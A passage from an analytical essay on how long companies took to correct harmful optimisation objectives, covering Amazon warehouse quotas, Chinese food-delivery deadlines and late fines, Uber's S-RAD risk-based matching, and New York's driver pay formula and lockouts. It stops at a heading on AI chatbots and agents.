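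The judge heard witnesses from both sides. The Senate staff did this less, since most of the 135 people they interviewed had come forward with complaints. But the judge ruled that the state had failed to prove its case, not that the pace was safe. A regulator may need stronger proof to penalise a company than a company needs to try a slower pace.

### What outside pressure changed

The public learned about the injuries before Amazon began its own causal study. In November 2019 the investigative news organisation Reveal published Amazon's internal injury records and linked them to the company's drive for speed. A second investigation followed in September 2020. Amazon denied misleading anyone and attributed its rising injury rates to generous recuperation time, as Peters reported in *Amazon says rising injury rates are due to generous recuperation time*. In 2021 the *Washington Post* published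 *Amazon warehouse workers suffer serious injuries at higher rates than other firms*, Greene and Alcantara's analysis of data that Amazon had reported to the government.

That spring Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, promised to make Amazon "Earth's Safest Place to Work", and the company set a goal of halving its injury rate by 2025. This made injuries one of the main figures senior managers were accountable for, but it did not change individual workers' quotas.

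| Date | Pressure | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 and September 2020 | Reveal's investigations | Disclosure of injuries |
| 2021 and 2022 | Washington State's citations | Nothing lasting, since a judge overturned them |
| By December 2024 | Quota laws in four states | Disclosure of quotas and discipline |
| June 2024 | California's fine of nearly $6 million | Disclosure of quotas |
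| December 2024 | Federal ergonomics settlement | Workstations and the handling of hazards |

The state laws require warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and the penalties for missing them. New York enacted its law in December 2022. Disclosure helps workers judge whether a warning is fair, but an employer can comply without changing the quota. The laws' effect also depends on what counts as a quota. When California fined Amazon, the company answered that it did not have fixed quotas. If the standard depends on how fast a worker's colleagues work that week, there may be no number to disclose in advance.

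A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would forbid any quota that stops workers from following safety rules or using the toilet. This would limit the rate employers could require, though they could still reward speed up to that limit.

Federal inspectors came closest to addressing the rate. In early 2023 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reported ergonomic hazards at a series of Amazon sites. By 23 February there were seven, including a delivery station in Colorado Springs, according to the trade publication ISHN. At several sites OSHA recommended fewer repetitions or more breaks, roughly what Amazon's own researchers had proposed.

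The December 2024 settlement covered Amazon's warehouses across OSHA's jurisdiction. According to RTTNews' *Amazon reaches settlement with OSHA on working conditions*, the company agreed to pay $145,000, adopt safety measures and let inspectors in for two years. It also accepted a process for resolving ergonomic hazards that workers report. The article mentions no limit on work rates. Amazon made a profit of $36.9 billion in 2023, which equals the OSHA penalty about every two minutes and California's fine in less than an hour and a half.

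### Fewer injuries under the same objective

Amazon missed its 2025 goal for the injury rate in its US warehouses. In 2024 the rate was still more than 80% above the goal, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), and 38% of Amazon's US workers were in buildings where the rate had risen since 2023. The center is a coalition that campaigns against Amazon's practices, but it used injury data that Amazon had submitted to OSHA.

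Amazon reported that its recordable injury rate in US warehouses fell 16% in 2025 and was 39% lower than in 2019. Applying that 39% drop to the Senate committee's 2019 figure would give a 2025 rate of about 5.5 injuries per 100 workers. The rate of injuries that kept people off work did not improve in 2025, though it was 79% lower than in 2019.

Amazon attributes its progress on injuries to redesigned equipment, robots that lift and carry, and training, on which it has spent more than $2.5 billion since 2019. Its software also directs workers to store and pick more items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, a change the company says reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average. These measures can prevent injuries by making each movement less harmful, but they don't change what the company rewards, and the work rate still determines how many movements a person makes. Amazon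 does not mention work rates or discipline for slowness in its account of this progress.

Enforcement continued in 2026. Union members at a New York warehouse won a state investigation after saying Amazon had ignored state safety laws, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. The two-year access Amazon granted federal inspectors ends in December 2026.

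Amazon's quotas are therefore an open case. The best date for Amazon's knowledge of the problem is August 2020, when Soteria's report and the managers' reason for refusing were both in writing. The last firm evidence that the old objective was still in place is a September 2024 letter in which Amazon's lawyers confirmed that the slowest 5% could still face discipline. That gives a minimum delay of 49 months. If Soteria's evidence is considered too weak, counting from Elderwand in 2021 shortens the minimum to about three years. In Core AI's view, speed caused no harm, so there was nothing to correct, but Core AI never tested the rates that Amazon expects.

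## Press exposure as the trigger in Chinese food delivery

On 8 September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of the software that times food deliveries. It described riders who sped, ran red lights and rode against the traffic because the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, gave them too little time and docked their pay when they were late. Both companies announced changes the next day, responding much faster than Amazon did to press reports about its warehouse work rates. But they took about five more years to stop docking pay for lateness across the country.

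### How riders shorten their own deadlines

Delivery platforms use machine learning to predict how long each order will take. *STTM* (2024) describes the usual task as predicting the time between a customer placing an order and the rider handing it over. Ele.me has a model for this. Meituan later trained a model to predict riders' routes, using 10 million routes they had taken. According to *MRGRP* (2025), using the predicted routes reduced the average error in arrival times by about 15%.

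Riders' past behaviour is sensible data for predicting delivery times, but using it becomes a problem when the company turns the prediction into a deadline and fines riders who miss it. According to Chuang's (2020) English translation of *Renwu*'s investigation, a gig rider who was one minute late could lose half the delivery fee. One rider in Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved five minutes on each order. If the software records only that the order arrived quickly, it treats the faster time as achievable. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) called this a vicious cycle, in which riders race to meet a time limit and the software then shortens it.

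An example with invented numbers shows how the loop works. Suppose a 3-kilometre delivery takes 40 minutes on average if the rider obeys every traffic rule. Riders aim to arrive five minutes before the deadline, in case they have to wait for a lift. The software sets each new deadline at the previous round's average time plus two minutes.

| Round | Deadline (minutes) | Riders' average time | Time saved by breaking traffic rules | Next deadline |
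|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 42 | 37 | 3 | 39 |
| 3 | 39 | 34 | 6 | 36 |

A rider who always obeys the rules has five minutes to spare in the first round but is, on average, a minute late in the third, without slowing down. Engineers may not notice a problem, because the model's predictions of faster deliveries remain accurate if riders speed up. The loop continues until riders cannot go any faster or the company changes the rule. In this example, a margin of five minutes instead of two would have kept the deadline at 45 minutes.

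This loop was probably not the only reason the real deadlines fell. Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years, told *Renwu* that the company had three times sent him notices to speed up, which sounds more like a decision by managers than a gradual change in a model. Better route planning may also have saved some time safely. But riders' faster times would have made each cut look achievable to the managers who ordered it.

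### Shorter deadlines and more accidents

Jin recalled that Meituan's longest time limit for a 3-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me rider in Beijing said the shortest limit he had seen for 2 kilometres dropped from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. These are individual recollections, but they fit the industry's figures, in which the average delivery took 10 minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

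*Reducing traffic violations in the online food delivery industry*, a study in Xi'an, found that the usual delivery limit of 30 to 40 minutes included the trip to the restaurant and the wait there. Riders often had 20 to 30 minutes, or less, to take the food to the customer.

Shanghai has published some accident figures that combine food and parcel couriers. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) gives the 2017 figures, and Caixin gives those for the first half of 2019.

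| | Whole of 2017 | First half of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road accidents | 117 | 325 |
| Deaths | 9 | 5 |
| Injuries | 134 | 324 |

Accidents per month rose more than fivefold, but deaths per month barely changed. Deaths are harder to overlook than minor crashes, so part of the rise in accidents may come from more complete counting. The number of couriers was also growing. Meituan and Ele.me riders each accounted for about a third of the 2019 accidents. The figures show that the work was dangerous, but not how much of the danger came from the deadlines.

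Research on riders has not settled that question either. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 sources and concluded that it was plausible but not established that platform rules lead to injury through time pressure, fatigue and risky riding. Most of the studies surveyed riders only once, so they could not show which of these came first. One survey in Hangzhou does support the link. Riders there knew they were likely to crash and took risks anyway, mainly because of money and strict time limits. If so, safety lessons alone would not help them much.

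Long hours and pay per order also push riders to hurry. A Guangzhou survey cited by Xu and colleagues found that riders worked a median of 63 hours a week. *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China* (Mao, Tian and Liu, 2025) reports a survey of 1,092 riders in three other cities, who delivered an average of 39 orders in a ten-hour day, or about one every 16 minutes. Platforms typically allowed about 30 minutes per order, so riders must often have carried several at once. A rider given more time per order could use it to take on more orders instead of slowing down.

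### The first response

*Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publisher, and its reporters spent six months on the investigation. Readers viewed it more than 3 million times on the social network Weibo.

Ele.me responded first, on 9 September. It said it would let customers give their rider five or ten extra minutes and would stop penalising riders with good records for lateness. Hours later, Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer, according to Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’*. Meituan also said it would reduce penalties and allow more time in dangerous weather.

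Ele.me's button left the deadline unchanged unless a customer chose to extend it, and many people complained that the company was passing its responsibility on to its customers. Meituan's buffer could have done more, depending on how the company applied it. In the invented example, the next deadline after round three is 36 minutes. Adding eight minutes once would raise it to 44, but the loop would then take off three minutes each round, and three rounds later the deadline would be 35. If the company instead added eight minutes every time it calculated a deadline, the margin would be ten minutes, more than the five that riders keep in reserve, and the deadline would stop falling.

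Some readers doubted that extra time would help. One commenter quoted by Sixth Tone predicted that riders would use the added minutes to take more orders, which their per-order pay encouraged.

It is hard to tell when the companies learned that their deadlines were dangerous, because no internal study of the question has leaked. In an April 2018 interview, the head of Meituan's delivery algorithm team said the company worried about riders having accidents. Its solution was a voice-controlled headset that would let riders put down their phones, so the company may have blamed distraction more than deadlines. None of the riders *Renwu* interviewed had received a headset.

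The safest knowledge date is therefore 8 September 2020, when the public found out. Counting from this date probably makes the companies' response look faster than it was. Leaked documents and a Senate investigation provided earlier dates for Facebook and Amazon, and similar records from Meituan might do the same.

### State guidance and the longest of four estimates

Sheehan and Du (2022) point out in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that the investigation was well timed. The Chinese government was about to begin a campaign against the country's largest technology companies, and state media took up the criticism of the platforms. But the police detained riders who tried to organise strikes.

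On 26 July 2021, seven government departments issued guidance on riders' working conditions. It told platforms to relax delivery times appropriately and not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, according to Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021). A month later, the internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, including a provision on software that assigns work. As a result, Meituan and Ele.me had to file descriptions of their algorithms with the regulator.

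Meituan explained its method to the public on 10 September 2021. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) lists four estimates for each order:

- A machine-learning model makes a prediction from the details of the order and from local supply and demand.
- A second estimate allows for the city's geography, its traffic and any pandemic controls.
- A third considers how long each stage usually takes, including the cooking.
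- A fourth depends mainly on distance.

The deadline is the longest of the four:

deadline = max(model, city, stages, distance)

If the estimates were a hypothetical 34, 37, 39 and 36 minutes, the rider would get 39. The model can therefore predict a very fast delivery without shortening the deadline, as long as another estimate is longer.

Whether this stops the loop depends on how the other three estimates are calculated. If riders speed for long enough, the usual time for each stage also falls, and the longest estimate can then fall too. An estimate based on distance and a fixed, lawful speed would not. It is unclear from Caixin's description whether Meituan used a fixed speed or derived it from how fast riders travelled.

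Riders' more immediate objection was that the time included the cooking. In the example, if the 39 minutes include 12 for the kitchen and the restaurant takes 20, the rider has 19 minutes left instead of 27. Meituan's algorithm specialist had admitted that cooking times were hard to predict, and one rider told *Renwu* he had waited 40 minutes for a soup. The platform could not predict the delay and the cook was not fined for it, so the rider had to make up the time on the road. Meituan said in September 2021 that it was working on extra time for delays at restaurants and in bad weather.

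Later that year, more than a dozen riders told AFP reporters Seow and Zhang that little had changed. One of them, Zhuang Zhenhua, said he now had 30 minutes for an order within 2 kilometres, compared with 40 to 50 when he started. Another, Liu, said riders still took the blame when the kitchen was slow. Meituan replied that it used the longest of the four estimates, added a buffer and put riders' safety first. Both accounts may be accurate, because all four estimates could be too short.

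State pressure affected the companies' work. An employee at one of them told Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms became a top engineering priority around this time. In its filing, Ele.me stressed that it would not use the minimum delivery time. But neither this filing nor Meituan's explanation includes typical deadlines from before and after the changes, so it is impossible to say when deadlines improved or by how much.

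### From fines to points

The end of the fines is easier to date. Most of the timeline comes from Meituan, as reported by the business reporter 赵 (2026) in *骑手超时罚款退场！* ("Late fines for riders make their exit").

| Date | Event | Months since *Renwu*'s report |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2020 | Ele.me and Meituan announce their first changes | 0 |
| 26 July 2021 | The government tells platforms to relax deadlines | 10 |
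| 10 September 2021 | Meituan explains its four estimates | 12 |
| 2022 | Meituan tests the removal of fines for full-time riders | 16 to 27 |
| December 2024 | Meituan starts a test for gig riders in the city of Quanzhou | 51 |
| 26 August 2025 | Meituan promises to end all late fines by the end of the year | 59 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Meituan's late fines end nationwide | About 64 |
| 26 November 2026 | The national trade union federation announces that both platforms have ended late fines | 74 |

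Sources differ slightly on when Meituan finished. *美团推进算法治理优化* ("Meituan improves its algorithm governance") (云飞, 2026), which is based on the company's own account, gives 2025. *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives early 2026. Ele.me, now Taobao Flash Sale, was replacing its fines with a service score during 2025. By May 2026, the main platforms in Shanghai had all stopped deducting pay for lateness, according to *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (上海市市场监督管理局, 2026), a reply from the city's market regulator to members of the city's legislature.

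Riders had some part in the later reforms. In April 2025 Ele.me and representatives of Shanghai's couriers signed an agreement on pay, order assignment, delivery times and routes. Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, describes it as the first agreement of its kind in China and says the city government brokered it. The regulator had also been collecting riders' complaints, a large share of which were about fines and deductions.

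The national federation's talks then covered 18 companies in four industries, with more than 25 million workers. 赵 explains that reform had previously been left to each platform, and that companies feared losing out to rivals if they moved first. A judge in New Mexico had a similar worry about restricting Meta alone. An industry-wide agreement reduces the risk of moving first because competitors have to give up the same advantage.

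*Renwu*'s report clearly triggered the first response, since both companies acted within a day. It explains less well why the fines ended more than five years later. The report put deadlines on the government's agenda, but officials and the state-run union then pressed the companies through guidance, inspections and negotiation. Fear of losing customers to a faster rival would help explain why the companies needed that pressure even after the public had turned against them.

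### Whether the target changed

Meituan replaced its fines with a card that works like the points on a driving licence. A gig rider loses points for late deliveries and earns them for punctual ones. A rider whose score falls too low has to take a training course or stop accepting orders for a time. Taobao Flash Sale also deducts points for lateness and gives riders with high scores extra rewards.

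Riders can therefore still lose money for being late, but each late order now matters much less. Before, a rider at a red light with one minute left could lose half the fee by stopping. Now the rider would lose some points, which he can earn back or may not need. *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), an article on the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网, quotes a rider who said he no longer panicked at red lights. Another said the change made little difference to him because he was usually on time, and that he would like five to ten more minutes per order.

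The second rider's request is about the deadline, which the new card does not change. Ending the fines was a partial correction because it removed some of the incentive for dangerous speed, and it came about 64 months after the knowledge date. But the platforms still choose the time they use to measure punctuality.

上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026), another reply from the market regulator, states that the main platforms in Shanghai now use a minimum deadline of 30 minutes when assessing riders on short trips, and add time when a kitchen is slow or a building refuses entry. This floor constrains the loop, because deadlines on short trips cannot fall below 30 minutes however fast riders go.

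How much the floor helps a rider depends on the delivery distance. One Meituan rider told *Renwu* about having 20 minutes for a 1-kilometre delivery, and the floor would give that rider 10 more minutes. The Beijing rider who complained in 2019 about having 30 minutes for 2 kilometres would gain nothing. Mao and colleagues described 30 minutes as typical, which is about the same as the floor.

In late July 2026, platforms in parts of Suzhou began recording how long riders waited at red lights and adding that time to the deadline, so that stopping no longer makes an order late. *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and their competitor JD have promised trials in Beijing.

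Meituan has also used a simpler version, which gives every rider extra time equal to the average wait at each junction, whether they stop at a red light or run it. The Suzhou version adds time only for actual waiting. Under either version, a rider who runs a red light can start the next paid order sooner. Meituan partly offset this in 2025 by spending 70 million yuan on nearly 1.28 million rewards for obeying traffic rules, or about 55 yuan each.

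Customers can also keep up the pressure on riders. *Renwu* found that the arrival time on a customer's phone could be earlier than the rider's deadline, in one screenshot by 33 minutes. Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Becomes Judgment*, interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers in China and found that customers often read a stationary dot on the map or a later arrival time as a sign of negligence. Some couriers chose routes that would look right on the map over faster ones. Platforms have begun to show customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute, which should make fewer riders look late when they are on time.

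Some riders may also answer to a contractor rather than the platform. Both companies began outsourcing their riders in 2017. When *Renwu* investigated, a high rate of late orders reduced a delivery station's income, and stations ranked in the bottom tenth of their region risked being dropped. If the platforms still rank stations this way, station managers have a reason to punish lateness even though the app no longer does. The union federation seems aware of the problem, since it now plans to extend the agreements to branches and contractors.

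### Accidents since the reforms

The reforms may have made riders safer, but there is little public evidence to check this against. Wang Haisu, a Shanghai traffic police officer who took part in Ele.me's reform, linked the old algorithm to red-light running and riding against traffic. Li reports that violations and accidents have fallen since the new one took effect, but gives no figures. The Ningbo article reports that late orders rose by about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12% in cities that tested removing fines. It names no source for these figures, which measure service rather than safety.

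Other accounts come from the companies or from state media. Meituan reports that riders in one trial waited 18% less time per order at restaurants, and that it now logs riders off after 12 hours of carrying orders. A Meituan team leader who works with more than 110 riders told Ji that he used to carry up to 12 orders at once and now gets six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines. He knows the job well, but he is one person speaking to a state newspaper about his own platform.

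The independent surveys of working hours do not compare riders before and after the change. Xu and colleagues, who searched for research published through March 2026, found few studies that tested any remedy.

Meituan removed its fines in different cities at different times, which should allow a good test of how they affected riders' safety. It started in Quanzhou in December 2024 and had ended the fines in more than 70 cities a year later. If the fines caused dangerous riding, traffic violations should have fallen first in the cities where Meituan ended the fines first, and by more than in cities that still had them. Shanghai's traffic police already send each platform a daily report of its riders' violations. If other cities keep similar records, researchers could use them to make this comparison, but the police or the platforms would have to release the data.

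## Regulators and courts as the trigger in ride-hailing

Passengers have filed more than 3,000 lawsuits against Uber over sexual assault and harassment by drivers. The lawsuits have made internal records public, and one passenger won $8.5 million, but Uber made its main safety change to matching before the federal courts grouped the cases in 2023. In New York City, a regulator wrote the formula for drivers' minimum pay. Uber and Lyft then held pay down by locking drivers out of their apps, and the city took more than a year to fix the formula.

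### A risk score for each match

In *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025), Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Uber pairs riders with drivers according to proximity, the requested route and other factors. Uber can measure within minutes whether a pick-up was quick, but it learns of an assault only if someone reports it, and its own employees thought that many victims probably did not report them.

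By 2016 Uber was studying sexual violence on its trips, and its data scientists reported that safety incidents were rare but predictable. The Star's *Uber's festering sexual assault problem* (2025), a syndicated *New York Times* investigation based partly on sealed court records, describes a 2017 presentation on a model that used 43 predictors to forecast which pairings of driver and passenger might lead to an incident. The predictors included complaints about a "creepy driver", earlier safety incidents and the number of bars near the pick-up. Uber called the resulting tool Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, it "correctly anticipated 15% of sexual assaults" on Uber's basic service. By 2022 Uber was using it across the United States.

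The 15% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of trips S-RAD flagged. A tool that flagged 15% of trips at random would also catch about 15% of assaults. If S-RAD flagged 1% of trips, those trips would be 15 times as likely as the average trip to involve an assault.

Even then, almost all the flagged trips would be safe. Uber disclosed 12,522 reports of serious sexual assault in the United States from 2017 to 2022, over 6.3 billion trips, or about one report per 500,000 trips. If the flagged trips were 15 times as risky, Uber would have to cancel about 33,000 of them to prevent one reported assault. Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, similarly argues against blocking risky trips in *Uber's record on safety is clear* (2025), warning that refusing all late-night requests from bars would strand people and encourage them to drive drunk or walk home unsafely.

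But Uber can also respond to a high score by sending a different driver. It has not published how it combines risk with distance, but a simple version would choose the driver with the lowest cost:

cost of a match = minutes until pick-up + w × risk score

Suppose one driver is 3 minutes away with a risk score of 0.8, and another is 8 minutes away with a score of 0.3. The software adds the wait in minutes to *w* times the risk score and sends the driver with the lower total. If *w* is 5, the totals are 7 and 9.5, so it sends the nearer driver. If *w* is 20, the totals are 19 and 14, so it sends the safer driver, and the passenger still gets a ride but waits five minutes longer.

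In Nilles's general description of S-RAD, if a new rider requests a late-night trip from an area known for nightlife, the software may favour experienced drivers with good feedback on similar trips. She credits S-RAD with reducing the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports by 10% since its launch, though she does not explain how Uber measured this. Reports of serious sexual assault fell by 44% from 2017 to 2022, so by Uber's own account most of the improvement probably came from other measures.

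S-RAD is a correction because the software now counts predicted harm against a match, but the correction may be weak. According to an internal document from 2024, the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk", which could mean that *w* was too low or that no safer driver was nearby.

The July 2018 report on the Los Angeles test is the safest starting point for measuring the delay, because by then Uber had evidence that it could predict some assaults. From that date, the correction took at most 53 months, assuming the national launch came at the very end of 2022. Counting from the data scientists' 2016 report, it took about six years. Internal evidence most likely triggered the correction. Fear of lawsuits may have helped, since in 2018 Uber had stopped forcing passengers with assault claims into private arbitration.

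### The option of a woman driver

Uber was even slower to pair women drivers with women passengers, although its experiments found that this made rides much safer for both. In 2019 it began letting women drivers in Saudi Arabia choose women passengers, but it delayed doing so in the United States, partly because it feared discrimination lawsuits that it estimated could cost more than $100 million. Executives approved an American pilot in autumn 2024, then postponed it days after the presidential election because of the political climate.

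On 23 July 2025 Uber announced tests of an option to request a female driver in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit. It later extended the option across the country, according to Briefly's *Uber expands female driver option in the US amid mounting assault cases*. Only about one in five of Uber's American drivers is a woman, so passengers who use the option may wait longer. The objective does not change for other passengers, who are still matched in the usual way.

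The July announcement came 15 days after Breyer ruled that passengers could sue over the missing option as a defect in the app. The ruling may have affected the timing, but Uber had approved the pilot the year before.

Breyer also dismissed the claim that Uber's matching algorithm was a defective product for failing to block high-risk pairings. He compared the algorithm to a taxi dispatcher, who provides a service, and held that product-liability law did not cover it. Passengers could still argue that Uber had matched them negligently. But the ruling made it easier to sue over a missing setting than over the algorithm's objective, much as the New Mexico judge restricted Meta's notifications but not its ranking.

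### What the trials decided

In September 2025, a California state jury found that Uber had been negligent about safety but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the harm to a passenger (Carrier Management, 2026).

The first federal verdict against Uber came in Phoenix in February 2026. S-RAD had scored the passenger's trip 0.81 out of 1, and Uber had sent the driver without warning her, according to JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026). The score indicated elevated risk, though it cannot be a probability of assault, because assaults are far too rare. The jury still rejected her claims of negligence and defective design. It awarded her $8.5 million because Uber had led her to reasonably believe that the driver was acting on its behalf. Her lawyers had asked for $144 million, including punitive damages, but the jury refused to award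 punitive damages.

Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* (2026) reports that Uber said the verdict showed it had "acted responsibly" and promised to appeal over the judge's instructions to the jury. Consumer Notice, a site that offers claimants free case reviews, reports in *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) that passengers won the last two federal trials. In October 2026 Uber settled with a Texas woman just before opening statements in the third trial, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

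A trial about one assault is a poor way to test a matching objective. If S-RAD prevents 10% of reported incidents, the other 90% would still happen. A passenger assaulted after Uber matched her without the tool would therefore struggle to prove that it would have protected her, even though a 10% reduction across billions of trips would spare many people.

The Phoenix jury's reasoning avoids this difficulty because Uber can owe damages for a driver's assault even if it chose the driver carefully. If upheld on appeal, this reasoning would work like a negative weight on assaults for the whole company. An $8.5 million award for every serious assault would cost Uber about $17 per trip on average. The real cost is much lower because most assaults never reach a jury, but it would still give Uber a reason to accept slightly longer pick-up times.

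### How New York calculates drivers' pay

Quick pick-ups also depend on having idle drivers nearby, who cost a platform little if it pays only for trips. In a presentation, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) cited a study that found 85% of drivers for the largest companies earning less than the equivalent of the minimum wage. Since February 2019 the commission has required a minimum payment for each trip that also covers the time between trips:

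minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile ÷ share of miles with a passenger) + (minutes × rate per minute ÷ share of time with a passenger)

If drivers have a passenger for half of their working time, dividing the payment for each minute of the trip by 50% doubles it. The commission calls these shares of working time utilisation rates, and they are averages for the whole industry.

The commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives a sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes. With the rates it adopted that year, the calculation is:

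| | Length | Rate | Share with a passenger | Minimum pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 7.5 miles | $0.850 a mile | 68.5% | $9.31 |
| Time | 30 minutes | About $0.351 a minute | 53.3% | $19.76 |
| Total | | | | $29.07 |

The notice does not state the rate per minute, but the total implies it.

### Why locking drivers out kept pay down

Before the 2025 revision, both parts of the commission's formula used the share of logged-in time that drivers spent with passengers, which the commission checked every January. If the previous year's share was at least 53%, the formula used a fixed 58%. If it was lower, the formula used the actual figure from March. In 2024, the minimum for the sample trip was about $27.70. If the share had dropped to 52.9%, the minimum would have been about $30.40, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point could raise minimum pay by almost 10% for a year.

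The commission expected companies to keep the share up by recruiting fewer drivers, so that each one spent less time waiting. But companies could also stop waiting drivers from logging in. Suppose drivers are logged in for 1,000,000 hours and have passengers for 520,000 of them, a share of 52%. If the companies lock drivers out for 30,000 of the idle hours, the share rises to 520,000 ÷ 970,000, or 53.6%. Drivers carry no more passengers than before and may still spend those 30,000 hours waiting in their cars, but the hours are no longer counted.

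Uber began locking New York City drivers out of its app mid-shift in May 2024, and Lyft threatened to follow, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024). Uber said it did so when demand was low. For a follow-up investigation, described in Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*, Bloomberg gathered reports from more than 800 drivers and interviewed 118 of them. GIJN's *The Data Investigator's Toolkit* says lockouts happened at practically every hour and often in areas where demand exceeded supply. Drivers with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the investigation is better evidence of how widespread lockouts were than of the average loss.

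Some drivers said their pay had halved. One full-time driver told West Hawaii Today (2024) that he used to make up to $350 on a weekend day, before expenses, and now made less than $200. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance put the loss at $5,000 to $8,000 a year per driver, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2024). Multiplying that by the city's 81,000 app drivers gives roughly $400 million to $650 million a year. That is probably too high, because not everyone drives full time. Bloomberg estimated that each company had withheld "millions", but it modeled the effect on the pay formula, so its estimate may leave out the shifts that drivers lost.

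The companies blamed the pay law. They were partly right, since the formula charged them for drivers' idle time and also let them erase it. But they had continued to recruit more drivers than their trips could keep busy, which the formula was meant to discourage.

### Rewriting the formula

On 31 July 2024, the city dropped its threat of new pay rules after Uber and Lyft agreed to limit lockouts (Bloomberg Law, *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts*, 2024). Five weeks later, *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (Khafagy, 2024) described a driver in Queens who woke up locked out again. Uber stopped the lockouts that month, but the commission proposed a binding rule in January 2025 and adopted it in June. The rule took effect on 1 August (the commission's *Driver Pay (High-Volume For-Hire Vehicles)*, 2025).

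The new rule made three main changes:

- It fixed the shares at 53.3% of time and 68.5% of distance, using data from 12 months without lockouts. The commission no longer updates them automatically.
- Companies must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access on a given day. Once drivers log in, companies must normally let them keep working for 16 hours. Each violation carries a $500 fine.
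- Companies must report why a driver became unavailable, including when they did it to manage the supply of drivers.

Fixing the shares is a correction, because locking out idle drivers no longer automatically keeps pay down. The access rule is a constraint. It matters because the commission can still change the shares later, and companies might expect it to base the new shares on data that lockouts have distorted.

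The correction also removed the automatic penalty for having too many drivers. If drivers had passengers for only 45% of their time, the formula would still assume 53.3%. The time part of their pay would then be about 16% too low for the hours they worked, and it would stay too low until the commission rewrote the rule.

Drivers also disagreed about whether the new formula was generous. A commenter on the commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025) complained that the payment per mile had fallen from $1.41 to $1.24. The commission's sample trip pays 5% more than in 2024, but a faster trip of 20 miles in 30 minutes pays about the same as it did then.

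The new rule came 13 months after Bloomberg's first report. But the companies had also used lockouts in 2019, the year the pay rule began. If the commission understood the weakness then, it took about six years to correct its own metric.

### Capping surge prices in emergencies

Surge pricing raises fares when ride requests outnumber available drivers. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, passengers complained about Uber's higher fares. In July 2014, about 20 months later, Uber agreed with the state's attorney general to cap its prices during emergencies.

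The cap was a constraint, because Uber could still raise fares with demand up to the limit. This may have been a better remedy than abolishing surge pricing. Higher fares can persuade drivers to go out in difficult conditions, so abolishing them could have left some passengers without a ride at any price.

### What courts and regulators can each obtain

| Case | Start of the delay | Change | Delay |
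|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in Uber's matching | Report on the Los Angeles test, July 2018 | S-RAD in use nationwide by 2022 | At most 53 months |
| New York's pay formula | Bloomberg's report, June 2024 | New rule, August 2025 | 13 months |
| Emergency surge prices | Hurricane Sandy, October 2012 | Price cap, July 2014 | About 20 months |

The pay formula has the shortest delay, partly because the commission owned the formula and could rewrite it without persuading Uber. If the delay were measured from 2019, it would be the longest of the three. Unlike the other two delays, the surge-pricing delay ends with a constraint rather than a correction.

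Courts can force a company to hand over private records. Uber had published only its 12,522 reports of serious assault, but the litigation revealed that 400,181 trips from 2017 to 2022 had led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct. Uber says about three-quarters of these reports were less serious, such as flirting or comments about appearance, and that it had not audited them. No central database covers such incidents across the industry, and Congress has had its audit office, GAO, study what data exist. In April 2026 Breyer asked Uber to answer questions about preserving S-RAD, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation re Extension of Time for Uber to Respond to Court Inquiry* (2026). Some regulators can also demand internal documents, but the New York commission relies mainly on the data its rules require companies to report.

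That data covers every trip and keeps arriving, whereas a lawsuit usually addresses past harm. The commission receives each available vehicle's location at least once a minute. It can also change the rules for Uber and Lyft on the same day, so neither loses business by changing first. Its pay rule sets the pay rate directly, while the warehouse quota laws mostly require disclosure. The commission did not need to prove that a lockout had harmed a particular driver.

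To judge whether Uber gives enough weight to safety, an authority would need S-RAD's scores and a steady supply of trip data. It could then check how often the software passed over a safer driver a few minutes further away, and whether passengers on those trips reported more assaults.

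## How fast AI chatbots and agents have been corrected

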